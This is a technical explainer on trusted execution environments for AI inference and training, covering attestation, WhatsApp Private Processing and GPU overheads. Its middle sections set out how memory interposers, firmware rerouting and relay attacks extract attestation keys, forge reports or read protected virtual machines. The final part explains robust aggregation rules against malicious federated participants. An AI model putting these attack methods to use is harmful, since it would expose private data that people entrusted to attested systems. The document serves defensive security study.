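The GPU can't provide this protection alone, because the virtual machine runs the driver, has full power to configure the GPU and holds the data before the GPU receives them. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also bypasses the GPU's protections.

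The stranger's home GPU probably wouldn't support this mode. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the H100, the newer B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 as GPUs that do, and all three are professional products.

### One request to WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, which normally rules out sending them to an AI model on a server. Private Processing is Meta's system for summarising unread messages or suggesting replies without letting Meta see the text. It runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and on H100 GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes the path of a request:

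1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs a genuine WhatsApp app but not whose phone it is.
2. It contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the phone's internet address. Meta's gateway checks the credential and picks a server without knowing who is asking. This makes it hard to steer one person's messages to a compromised machine.
3. The chosen virtual machine creates a new key pair and asks the AMD processor for a report. The report covers the hash of the public key, the phone's nonce and evidence about the software.
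4. The phone checks the report. If any check fails, it sends no messages.
5. If the checks pass, the phone and the virtual machine set up session keys that nobody else holds, and the phone sends the encrypted messages. The first virtual machine may pass them to others that run the models, over connections with the same kind of attestation.
6. The answer returns in encrypted form, and the servers keep no copy of the messages.

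In step 4, the phone checks AMD's certificate chain against a root key built into the app, and also checks the nonce, the public key and the minimum firmware versions. It relies on the virtual machine's measured software to check the GPU at startup, and to shut the machine down if that check fails, rather than checking the GPU itself.

The phone must also decide whether $m$ is acceptable, even though Meta updates the software every week. Before Meta uses a new component, it sends the component's hash to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which adds it to a public log and signs it. The phone accepts only components that have a valid Cloudflare signature and have not expired or been revoked. Meta could still deploy a version that leaks messages, but doing so would leave a public record.

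The usefulness of that record depends on what outsiders can inspect. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs themselves, sometimes after a delay of about 90 days when a security fix is still confidential. It publishes only hashes of the models and their standing instructions. Those instructions matter when a model uses the optional web search feature, because it writes queries of up to 100 characters that leave the TEE unencrypted. Meta says it designed the instructions to put as little as possible into the queries. Researchers can't read the instructions, but users can see each query and switch web search off.

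Apple runs a similar service, Private Cloud Compute, for requests that are too demanding for its devices. It started in 2024 on Apple's own chips and in its own data centres, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. In 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud, where it combines Intel TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). Google Cloud also offers developers tools to build apps that encrypt prompts so that only an attested server can decrypt them.

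### How much slower language models run

The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in confidential mode because data inside it are not encrypted. Delays arise when data or commands pass between chips. Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai measured these delays in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) by running the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off.

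With standard software, confidential mode reduced the throughput of a small model on one GPU by 34 to 39%. The GPU normally sends each token's result to the CPU while it works on the next token, but in confidential mode the software waited for every transfer to finish. Moving the transfers to a separate thread reduced the loss to about 1% in most tests, though these tests used a different model.

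Each command from the CPU to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, generating a token for each of eight simultaneous requests took about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a single unit.

When a model runs on several GPUs, the traffic between them must also be encrypted. A tuned model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight when replies were 2,048 tokens long. With 256-token replies, the loss on eight GPUs was 14%, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, and the resulting slowdown is a larger share of the total time when the reply is short.

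Results for the older H100 are worse. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested models with 7 and 30 billion weights on a rented cloud server. In confidential mode, the first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive, and throughput fell by 15% and 17.5%. (The paper gives the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential figure.) The tests didn't identify what caused the slowdown, so better software might reduce it.

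A provider that keeps switching models loses more throughput, because the weights have to cross the encrypted link each time. In H100 tests by Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025), throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, which is equivalent to a 31 to 41% loss with it on. This overhead is still far smaller than that of a zero-knowledge proof.

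### Training across several GPUs

When $n$ GPUs average their gradients during training by passing pieces around a ring, each GPU performs $4(n-1)$ encryption or decryption operations per average. The largest version of GPT-2 needs 142 averages per training step, or 1,704 operations on each of four GPUs. Lee and colleagues found that this made training GPT-2 41.6 times slower, while the average across six models was 8.68 times slower. Sending the gradients in larger batches reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 to about three times.

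Those figures are probably too pessimistic for current hardware. NVIDIA had not released a driver for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption with their own software. Asad and Grunseid tested eight B200s, which support encrypted links between GPUs, and found that training steps took 11 to 13% longer for two models with about 40 billion weights. One of the models took 24% longer when trained with 8-bit numbers.

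All these GPUs were in a single machine. Between machines, confidential mode blocks direct transfers from a GPU to the network card, so the data have to go through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead this adds.

### What a valid report establishes

If all its checks pass, the clinic knows that a genuine chip loaded the code with hash $m$ into a protected virtual machine and that only this virtual machine can decrypt what the clinic sends. The machine's operator also can't read the virtual machine's memory if the chip's protections hold. AMD's protections aren't designed to stop advanced physical attacks or some side-channel attacks, according to AMD's own list in Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, and researchers have found flaws in both AMD's and Intel's designs.

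The report does not show that the code is correct. A program that writes patients' names into an error log still has a valid hash, which is why Meta lets only pre-approved kinds of log message leave its virtual machines. The measurement also covers what was loaded, not everything that happens afterwards. Cheng and colleagues point out that TDX does not stop an attacker from using a bug to redirect a running program. If a malformed image file let someone take over the clinic's X-ray program, $m$ would stay the same.

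Attestation also does not show that the data are good, since an attested program learns from X-rays with altered labels just as it would from correctly labelled ones. Trusted execution environments do not guarantee availability either. The operator can switch the machine off or interfere selectively. If the operator runs the hospitals' aggregator and cuts off one hospital's connection, the attested program may correctly average the other nine updates, unless it is programmed to stop when one is missing.

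Anyone can verify the signature on an attestation report, but relying on the report requires trusting the manufacturer. Users of TDX have to trust Intel to design and make the chips properly, issue certificates only to genuine ones, and sign management software that matches the source code it publishes. With an NVIDIA GPU, they also rely on firmware that outsiders can't inspect. Meta's threat model excludes attacks that require collusion with its hardware vendors.

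An attestation report requires trust in the hardware manufacturer and is convincing only while its signing key remains secret, yet that key is inside a machine that an untrusted operator can open. A zero-knowledge proof is convincing without that trust, even if the operator built the machine.

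## How the owner of a machine can defeat its trusted execution environment

Since autumn 2025, researchers have extracted attestation keys from fully updated servers, using equipment that costs less than $1,000 and brief physical access to the servers' memory modules. Other attacks need only control of the firmware and software, which the owner of a machine already has. Still others exploit the way customers connect to the chip, without attacking the chip itself.

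### How encrypted memory gives away secrets

A server's main memory is on separate modules, so the data that the processor stores there travel along wires that the owner can reach. An interposer is a small circuit board that someone inserts between the processor and a memory module to observe or change this traffic. Encryption should make the traffic useless to an observer, but Intel's and AMD's server chips use deterministic encryption. The encrypted value $c$ depends only on the secret key $K$, the memory address $a$ and the data $m$:

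$$c = E_K(a, m)$$

The same data at the same address therefore always look the same when encrypted. Suppose one block of memory holds only the latest answer from the clinic's X-ray program, either "healthy" or "pneumonia". The stranger can't decrypt the block, but he sees only two values there. If he submits one X-ray whose answer he knows, he can read every later answer.

Cryptographic keys can leak in the same way. A program that signs a message may use its secret key to select a series of values from a table. Anyone who recognises those values in encrypted form learns the key piece by piece.

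Intel's older SGX chips for PCs did not have this weakness. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the newer design raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB but gave up protections against tampering and replayed data.

### Extracting the key that signs reports

Researchers made the WireTap attack public in September 2025. It exploits deterministic encryption on Intel servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now in use. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

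A month later, Chuang's team extended the method to current DDR5 memory with an attack called TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

The TEE.fail attack extracts the Intel-certified platform key on which both SGX and TDX reports depend. Chuang and colleagues used the key to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign any report on any computer. Intel's verification gave its highest rating to one forged report that contained nonsensical measurements, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain with TEEs.

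The team defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. They took a genuine GPU report from a different computer and presented it as their own alongside a forged processor report. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE. A clinic using such a service would have received valid reports for both the processor and the GPU while the stranger read its X-rays.

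AMD's newest server chips have an option, called ciphertext hiding, that can stop the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a virtual machine's memory. It doesn't hide the encrypted data on the wires to the memory modules. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine, though not AMD's own attestation key.

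### Why one stolen key can counterfeit many machines

A valid signature shows only that the signer had the key. In a working TEE, the hardware ensures that the key signs only true reports. A thief with a copy of the key can sign a report containing any combination of measurement, firmware version, nonce and user data. Checking the nonce and the public key doesn't stop him, because he can put the clinic's fresh nonce and his own public key in the report.

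The thief can also copy the key to a hundred ordinary computers and present each as a separate TEE. All the forged reports would lead back to the same processor's certificate, so a careful verifier might become suspicious. But a real server can host many virtual machines, so a repeated certificate does not prove fraud. Intel can revoke the certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft.

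In some systems, a single false machine can expose private data across the whole network. Secret Network is a blockchain for programs that handle private data, and its validators, the machines that run those programs, share a single master key. WireTap describes how a machine joined Secret's test network with a forged report and received the secret seed that the network gives to trusted members. The same kind of forgery made it possible to decrypt program data across all of Secret and a similar network, Phala.

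Better protection for the attestation key would not have kept Secret's master key safe. Chuang and colleagues also obtained it without a forged report, by reading a validator's private key from memory traffic.

### When the processor reads old data

Interposers can also change memory traffic. Battering RAM, another attack from autumn 2025, redirects memory addresses to let the attacker read and write memory that SGX protects. The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. Battering RAM worked despite the fixes Intel and AMD had issued for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team. DDR5's new command format blocks this redirection.

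*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a different method for DDR5. An interposer drops selected writes, so the processor later reads the old data as if they were current. The parts cost $159, and someone can install the device in minutes. After that, the attacker works entirely through software.

DDRop exploits a lack of freshness: the memory encryption gives the processor no way to tell whether data are the latest version. Adding an authentication code doesn't by itself fix this. Suppose the processor stores each encrypted value $c$ at address $a$ with a code $t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(a \,\|\, c)$, which only someone with the key $K$ can calculate. If an attacker changes $c$, the code no longer matches. But if the attacker keeps an old $c$ together with its old $t$, the pair still passes because it was once correct. For the processor to detect this, the code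 would also have to cover a counter that goes up with every write, and the processor would have to keep that counter where an attacker can't turn it back.

On Intel TDX, the missing writes affect page tables, which determine what physical memory a virtual machine can reach. Intel's trusted firmware clears a new page table by writing blank entries. If those writes disappear, the table keeps entries the attacker prepared earlier, which can point to any part of the server's memory.

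An attacker can then start a malicious virtual machine and replace its recorded launch measurement with that of an approved program. TDX signs a valid report that contains the false measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. In the clinic's case, the stranger could run a program that copies X-rays, and the report would still contain the hash that the hospitals published.

In TDX's default mode, DDRop also let the researchers read another customer's virtual machine. They corrupted its settings until debug mode came on, with a 50% chance of success at each attempt. They then copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings, so the machine showed no sign of the attack. TDX's stronger mode, which uses authentication codes, prevents this but not the forged measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*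 (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

| Attack | Memory | Protections affected | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | about $1,000 | reads secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | under $50 | reads and changes protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | under $1,000 | reads secrets, including Intel's attestation keys |
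| DDRop | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 | keeps old data in place, forges measurements on TDX |

### Attacks through firmware and software

The owner of an AMD server may not need an interposer. *Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack on SEV-SNP during server startup, when a security processor on the chip fills in SEV-SNP's table of page owners. The processor's writes travel over the chip's internal network, and the team rerouted some of them to a graphics card it controlled.

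The team believes the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the values the processor expected. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table was unprotected. The hypervisor could then change the table, turn on debugging for a virtual machine that had it disabled, and read and write that machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In a second test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software.

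Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The team modified the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so the chip is meant to withstand an attacker with this control. An AI server also normally has a graphics card already. The team tested only one chip, an EPYC 9135, but considers two older generations potentially affected. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces Mior and several related attacks to a gap between the chip's security requirements and an internal network that AMD designed for performance.

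Skyfall, an attack another team made public the same week, needs only control of the hypervisor. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. To save time, AMD's processors use a short hash of the address to predict where in the cache to look. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly use the wrong data before it completes the full check, and an attacker can learn about that data from the timing. *SKYFALL* identifies gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier attacks of this kind.

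If the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of that machine's saved state stays in the cache. Researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way. They had changed the test machine's operating system to pause at the right moment, which a real attacker could not do, but they say an attacker could instead use a known technique to run the machine one step at a time.

AMD can patch these flaws with new firmware, but it can't fix the memory encryption that way. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists security firmware for Mior and microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor) for Skyfall, both dated August 12. AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. A dishonest owner has no reason to install these updates, so the clinic has to reject reports from machines with older security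 firmware or microcode.

A host can also supply code that the launch measurement misses. When an operating system starts, it receives tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs for it to run. An attack called BadAML uses such a program to read and change a virtual machine's private memory from the inside. The launch measurement stays the same if it doesn't cover the tables. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* criticises Google Cloud for not publishing signed reference values for the tables. TDX can include the tables in its measurements, but someone has to configure it to do so and check the result.

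### A genuine report and the wrong machine

Customers often connect to a TEE through attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can redirect such a connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026). The customer checks a legitimate server's report but encrypts the data for the compromised machine.

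The report identifies the software but not the particular server the customer meant to reach. Including the hash of a public key in the report protects an X-ray only while the matching private key stays inside the TEE. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented these relay attacks. The affected systems include Edgeless Systems' Contrast and WhatsApp's Private Processing. One entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity.

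The failure of seven different methods suggests the problem goes beyond one product. But these attacks arguably break a particular way of using attestation rather than attestation itself. The chip still signs a true report, and a better protocol could fix the problem without new hardware. An internet standards group is already using formal verification, which checks a protocol's design mathematically, in its work on a replacement. Until a fix arrives, the clinic's X-ray can reach the wrong machine.

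Mistakes in the surrounding software can be serious too. The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's Private Processing and reported 28 findings, eight of high severity. Meta fixed the problems before the launch. A stranger who rents out one server probably could not pay for such an audit, so his customers would do better to rely on widely reviewed software than on software he wrote himself.

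### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD do not consider interposer attacks a failure of their products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position on such attacks unchanged. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

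SecurityWeek reported that after the Battering RAM attack, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to a memory encryption feature in some of its processors that can add protection. That advice makes sense for a company with its own data centre, but the clinic can't follow it because the stranger owns the machine.

### When the operator owns the machine

The chip makers' exclusion is reasonable for most cloud customers. Flashbots, which runs TEE services for blockchains, points out in *Mind the Gap* that a company renting a machine from Google has a contract, can go to court, and relies on Google to control access to the building. It contrasts this with networks whose participants are often anonymous competitors. The paper also mentions health institutes that train a shared model on patient data, whose position is close to that of the ten hospitals.

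In a network of strangers, the operator of a machine normally has physical access to it, so he does not need to get past a guard or bribe a technician. He can keep the server open on a bench for a month, retry failed attacks, and install any BIOS. The attestation report is the same whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or a garage.

Such an operator won't necessarily cheat. An attack takes skill, $1,000 and a weekend's work. That may not be worthwhile for a few X-rays, but it could be for a valuable model or a blockchain with millions of dollars at stake. DDRop's board designs and firmware are also public, so an attacker has less to work out.

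Using more operators helps with correct execution but makes confidentiality worse. Suppose each operator has compromised its TEE with probability $q$, independently of the others, and $N$ operators all run the same job on the same secret data. The probability that nobody is honest enough to expose a false result is $q^N$, while the probability that at least one operator can read the data is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

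With $q = 0.05$ and $N = 10$, the first is about one in ten trillion and the second is 40%. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since one person may own several of the machines. A network can split the data so that no operator holds all of it, but this adds computation and communication.

Companies that run TEE networks answer that their own machines are in data centres. Secret Labs, the company behind Secret Network, called a physical attack there "effectively impossible". It added that outsiders would gain nothing from attacking their own machines unless they could redirect users' traffic to those machines. Companies and customers now have reason to be less certain, because the relay attacks on attested TLS do redirect traffic, and DDRop needs only one brief visit, which an employee, contractor or someone in the supply chain could make.

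Governments can also compel access. The Ritual employee considers an interposer in a large provider's data centre conspicuous, because many people would have to know about it. A secret legal order to the provider would be quieter. In a passage the employee quotes, Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware transparency, argues that it is a mistake to try to eliminate all trust in the host. Glaze thinks confidential computing is valuable because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

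### What blockchain networks changed

The networks that WireTap and TEE.fail exposed had often let anyone with a valid attestation report join. The WireTap paper recommended that they also require permission. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them.

Secret now lets machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without individual approval, because Microsoft signs a statement that they run there. Other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a network vote. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, already limited participation to approved internet addresses. Phala (2025) told customers they could check that their work ran only on approved processors in verified data centres.

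These rules reduce the risk from unknown owners, but they also make the networks much less open. The hospitals might accept this, since they have to know who handles their data anyway, but a marketplace for home computers would lose most of its suppliers.

### Proving where a machine is

Phala, Secret and several other networks responded to TEE.fail by launching Proof of Cloud, a group whose members vouch for the location of one another's servers. In its first version, people have to check each processor to verify that a particular provider controls it, which makes the system hard to expand. The planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring were not yet in use when the Ritual employee reviewed it.

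Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre's owner signs a statement that it owns the processor with a given identity. The processor includes this identity in its attestation reports, so the clinic can check that it matches the one in the statement. Both Google and smaller hosting companies could issue such statements. At the time of that review, the tools had not shipped and AMD had announced no equivalent.

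A signed statement of ownership doesn't show what the host is running. Flashbots therefore designed Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines the TEE's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software a server has started. The TEE's report includes a hash of the TPM's key, and the customer checks that the measurements in the two reports agree. An attacker who pairs a TEE at home with a TPM in a data centre would fail the check. The design also covers the hypervisor on machines that a customer rents whole, but it needs more cooperation from the provider.

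Both designs rely on the provider's records. An approved machine that is stolen and not reset keeps its identity until the statement expires or the provider revokes it. A dishonest provider could hand approved machines to an outsider. If an attacker extracts the key from an approved machine during a short visit, reports forged with that key will carry the machine's approved identity.

### New keys and new memory encryption

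Changing keys limits how long a stolen key remains useful. A factory reset gives an Intel server a new platform identity, so statements of ownership for the old identity no longer apply. A network can also replace its master key regularly, though this doesn't protect data that a thief has already copied and can decrypt with the old key. Changing keys is weakest against a dishonest owner, who can repeat a 45-minute extraction after every change.

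A more lasting repair requires new hardware. With probabilistic encryption, the processor would add a fresh random value $r$ to each write, so that $c = E_K(a, m, r)$ and the same data would look different each time. An observer could then no longer recognise repeated values, which WireTap and TEE.fail rely on. An old ciphertext would still decrypt correctly, however, so the processor would also need a freshness check to stop DDRop. Both require extra stored values for every block of memory, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining such protections with large memories needs more research.

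Other researchers are trying to build chips that can withstand attacks by their owners. One approach regenerates the signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it, and probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The Trustless TEE Initiative, which supports this work, expects the signing component alone to take four years.

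## Aggregation rules that tolerate malicious participants

Trusted hardware, even if uncompromised, would show only that the research institute ran the agreed aggregation program. If that program takes a plain average, one malicious hospital can control the result. Suppose four honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one of the model's weights and a fifth sends 100. The mean is 20.8, but the median is 1.0 and the mean after dropping the highest and lowest values is about 1.03.

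The attacker can also aim precisely. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one participant can force any weighted average $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ to equal any target $U$, provided its own weight $\lambda_n$ isn't zero. It sends

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i x_i\Big)$$

The fifth hospital in the example can make the average −7 by sending $5 \cdot (-7) - 4 = -39$. To do this, it has to know what the others sent, which is a cautious assumption in the theory. Weighting the hospitals differently doesn't prevent the attack unless the attacker's weight is zero, and the aggregator doesn't know which hospital is the attacker.

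Robust rules therefore replace the average with a function that is not a weighted sum. In the formulas below, $x_i$ is the update from participant $i$, $n$ is the number of participants, $d$ is the number of model weights, and $f$ is the number of malicious participants the rule is meant to tolerate.

### Sorting each weight separately

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the submitted values for every weight. The trimmed mean instead drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values for each weight $k$ and averages the rest:

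$$u_k = \frac{1}{n-2f} \sum_{i \in M_k} x_{i,k}$$

Here $M_k$ is the set of participants whose values remain. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) is the origin of both rules in distributed training.

Both rules work if fewer than half of the participants are malicious. The median then always lies within the range of the honest values. A malicious value survives the trimming only if the rule has dropped $f$ values above it and $f$ below it. At most $f-1$ other participants are malicious, so each of those groups includes an honest value, and the malicious value lies between two honest ones.

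With very few participants, the trimmed mean and the median can give the same result. If four hospitals guard against one attacker, the trimmed mean is the average of the middle two values, which is also the median of all four.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Another approach compares whole updates. The simplest version picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers can defeat it. If a sixth hospital in the example joins the attack and sends 20.8, the mean of the other five values, the rule picks that value. This is because the sum of squared distances is always smallest at the mean.

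Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates when it scores each candidate:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, add up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, the set $N_i$:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2$$

3. Output the update with the lowest score.

With the original five values and $f = 1$, each score covers two neighbours. The two values of 1.0 each score 0.01, the 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and the 100 scores about 19,600, so Krum outputs 1.0. Krum's guarantee requires at least $2f+3$ participants, so ten hospitals can tolerate three attackers.

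Krum keeps only one update, so the result has all of that update's random noise. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, usually with $m = n-f$. Researchers have long preferred it in practice, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their error bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum. Their version counts one more neighbour than the original and needs only an honest majority.

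### Geometric median and centred clipping

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, without squaring:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^n \|z - x_i\|$$

The geometric median is robust because it minimises the sum of distances to the updates rather than the sum of squared distances, so each update pulls the result towards itself with the same force, however far away it is. For a single weight, the geometric median is the ordinary median. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) introduced the geometric median to federated learning.

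It has no direct formula, so the aggregator uses Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average and gives distant updates less weight:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \beta_i x_i}{\sum_i \beta_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{1}{\max(\varepsilon, \|v - x_i\|)}$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the example, the estimate starts at the mean of 20.8, moves to 6.8, then 2.5, then 1.4, and approaches 1.0 with more steps. Stopping early can leave a noticeable error, although *FedSECA* (2024) used only three steps when it tested the rule.

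Centred clipping starts from a reference point $v$, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each update can pull it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - v)\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right)$$

If $v = 1.0$ and the clipping radius $\tau$ is 0.5, the malicious 100 counts as only 0.5 above the reference, and the result after one step is 1.1. The rule comes from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), which found that accuracy changed little when $\tau$ varied from 0.1 to 1,000. Accuracy can't be this insensitive to $\tau$ under every attack, because with any radius above 99 the rule would leave the 100 unclipped and return the plain mean.

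Clipping shortens a malicious update but still includes it in the aggregate. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves a bias that grows with the share of attackers and with the differences between honest updates. The paper proposes a truncated-quadratic rule, which ignores any update farther than $\tau$ from the reference point. In the example, this rule would return exactly 1.0. The paper also proves that centred clipping can tolerate any malicious minority, which the 2020 paper had left open.

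### What each kind of rule overlooks

A rule that treats each weight separately can output an update unlike any that the participants sent. Suppose three honest hospitals send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ because each has patients with a disease that the others never see. The average and the geometric median are both $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, but the coordinate-wise median is $(0,0,0)$, so the model learns nothing about any of the three diseases.

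Small errors in separate weights also add up. If attackers shift each of a million weights by 0.001, the whole update moves by a distance of 1, a thousand times the shift in any one weight. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that in the worst case the error of coordinate-wise rules is $\sqrt d$ times that of the best estimators. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) nevertheless recommends them because they are simple and fast, and perform well when $d$ is small.

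Rules based on distance have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a large change to a single weight. If honest updates to a million weights typically differ by 0.01 in each weight, two honest updates are a distance of 10 apart. An attacker who copies an honest update and adds 5 to one weight produces an update only 5 away from the original. Krum may well select it, although a median of that one weight would have filtered out the change.

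Bulyan, a rule from 2018, combines the two approaches by selecting candidates with Krum and then taking a trimmed mean of each weight. It needs $4f+3$ participants to tolerate $f$ attackers, so ten hospitals could tolerate only one. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, points out that this rules out Bulyan for networks of four or six hospitals, and real medical collaborations often have no more than that.

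### Trusted data and learned weights

All these rules fail if most participants are malicious. *FLTrust* (2020) removes the need for an honest majority by giving the server a small, clean dataset of its own. In each round, the server:

1. trains on its own data to get a reference update $g_0$;
2. gives each participant a trust score $t_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$, which is 1 if the update $g_i$ points in the same direction as the reference and 0 if it is at a right angle or points away;
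3. rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them by trust score:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

If the reference value in the earlier example is 1.0, the malicious 100 counts as 1.0, and a value of −100 would be ignored. In the paper's experiments on six datasets, the method withstood a large share of malicious participants.

The hospitals' institute would need its own labelled X-rays, though, and Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that servers often have no such data. The data also need to be representative. If the institute had only X-rays of adults, the children's hospital would probably get a low score.

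Learned weights are a newer alternative that doesn't need reference data. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) optimise each participant's share of the average along with the model. The server sends out a trial model, participants report their error on it, and the server shifts weight towards updates that reduce the overall error. It also caps each participant's share and excludes a set number of participants. The remaining shares can differ, which helps when only a few honest participants have examples of a rare condition. The method needs two exchanges per round, but Parsa and colleagues found that it reached higher accuracy for the same number of exchanges.

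### Running costs

The table compares how the aggregator's work grows with the size of the model and the number of participants.

| Rule | Work per round grows with | Malicious participants tolerated | Out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $dn$ | fewer than half | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | $dn\log n$ | fewer than half | 4 |
| Krum, Multi-Krum (original conditions) | $n^2(d + \log n)$ | $n \ge 2f+3$ | 3 |
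| Geometric median | $dn$ for each step | fewer than half | 4 |
| Centred clipping | $dn$ for each step | fewer than half | 4 |
| FLTrust | $dn$, plus training on the reference data | no fixed limit | depends on the reference data |

For ten hospitals and a model with 100 million weights, even Krum needs only about 10 billion basic operations, far fewer than the training itself. With 1,000 phones, it would need about 100 trillion, a thousand times as many as the median would.

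### Averaging each participant's updates over time

Robust rules work best when honest updates are close together, because a malicious update then has little room to hide. One reason honest updates differ is random noise, since each hospital calculates its gradient on a small random batch of images. Momentum reduces this noise. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i^t$, each participant sends a running average:

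$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t$$

If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance eventually falls to $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ of the original. With $\beta = 0.9$, that is about 5%, so the standard deviation falls to about 23% of the original. The drawback is that the average includes gradients from older versions of the model.

The 2020 paper that introduced centred clipping combined it with momentum, partly to stop attackers who push the model slightly in the same direction every round. Each push can be small enough to pass for noise, but the pushes accumulate while the noise from honest participants cancels out.

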